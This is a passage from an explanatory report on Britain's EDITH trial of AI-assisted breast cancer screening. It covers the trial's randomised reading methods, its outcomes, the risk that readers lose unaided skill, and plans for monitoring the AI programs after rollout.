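Britain's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) could provide much of the missing evidence. It has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and Zhang reports that Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, in November. News reports give a figure of nearly 700,000 women, while the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres. Women take part unless they opt out.

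Each centre uses one AI program, chosen at random from those approved for the trial. A second random draw decides which of three methods applies to all the women at a given clinic on a given day:

| Group | Who reads |
|---|---|
| Control | Two people, without AI |
| AI after the reader | One person, then the AI in place of the second reader |
| AI triage | One person if the AI rates the risk as low, two if it rates it as high, with the AI's result available to them |

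Human arbitrators review disagreements and every mammogram in the triage group that has a very high AI score. If the AI cannot read a woman's images, two people read them. The analysis still counts her in her original group, so the results will show what each method achieves across a whole service.

The main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the researchers will do the main analysis without waiting for them. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, so complete three-year figures on interval cancers cannot be available before late 2031.

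EDITH measures reader behaviour as a secondary outcome. The researchers plan to examine how it varies with the AI program, its threshold, the readers' experience, batch length and reading time. They will also ask staff how they feel about the AI, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). The registry entry does not list a test of readers' unaided skill before and after they start using AI.

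The control group could partly serve as one. Each centre runs all three methods, so its readers will presumably keep reading some women's mammograms without AI for years, and the researchers could track how many cancers they find in those mammograms. A fall in that number would also distort the comparison between groups. The British services in Kelly and colleagues' study found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a 5% fall in unaided detection would create a difference of 0.4 per 1,000 in the AI's favour, two fifths of the gain the trial is designed to detect.

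EDITH's plans for the AI itself are more explicit. One aim is to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing programs on the trial's mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. Before the main trial starts, each centre has a short introductory phase in which two people read as usual and may also consider the AI's result. This phase lets staff check the installation and get used to the AI's output.

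The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. When the government announced the funding, the College's president, Katharine Halliday, said in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI "carries major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential. Monitoring also depends on staffing, because when a chart shows that the AI has gone wrong, the safe response is to return the affected machines to double reading, which requires enough people who can still read without AI.
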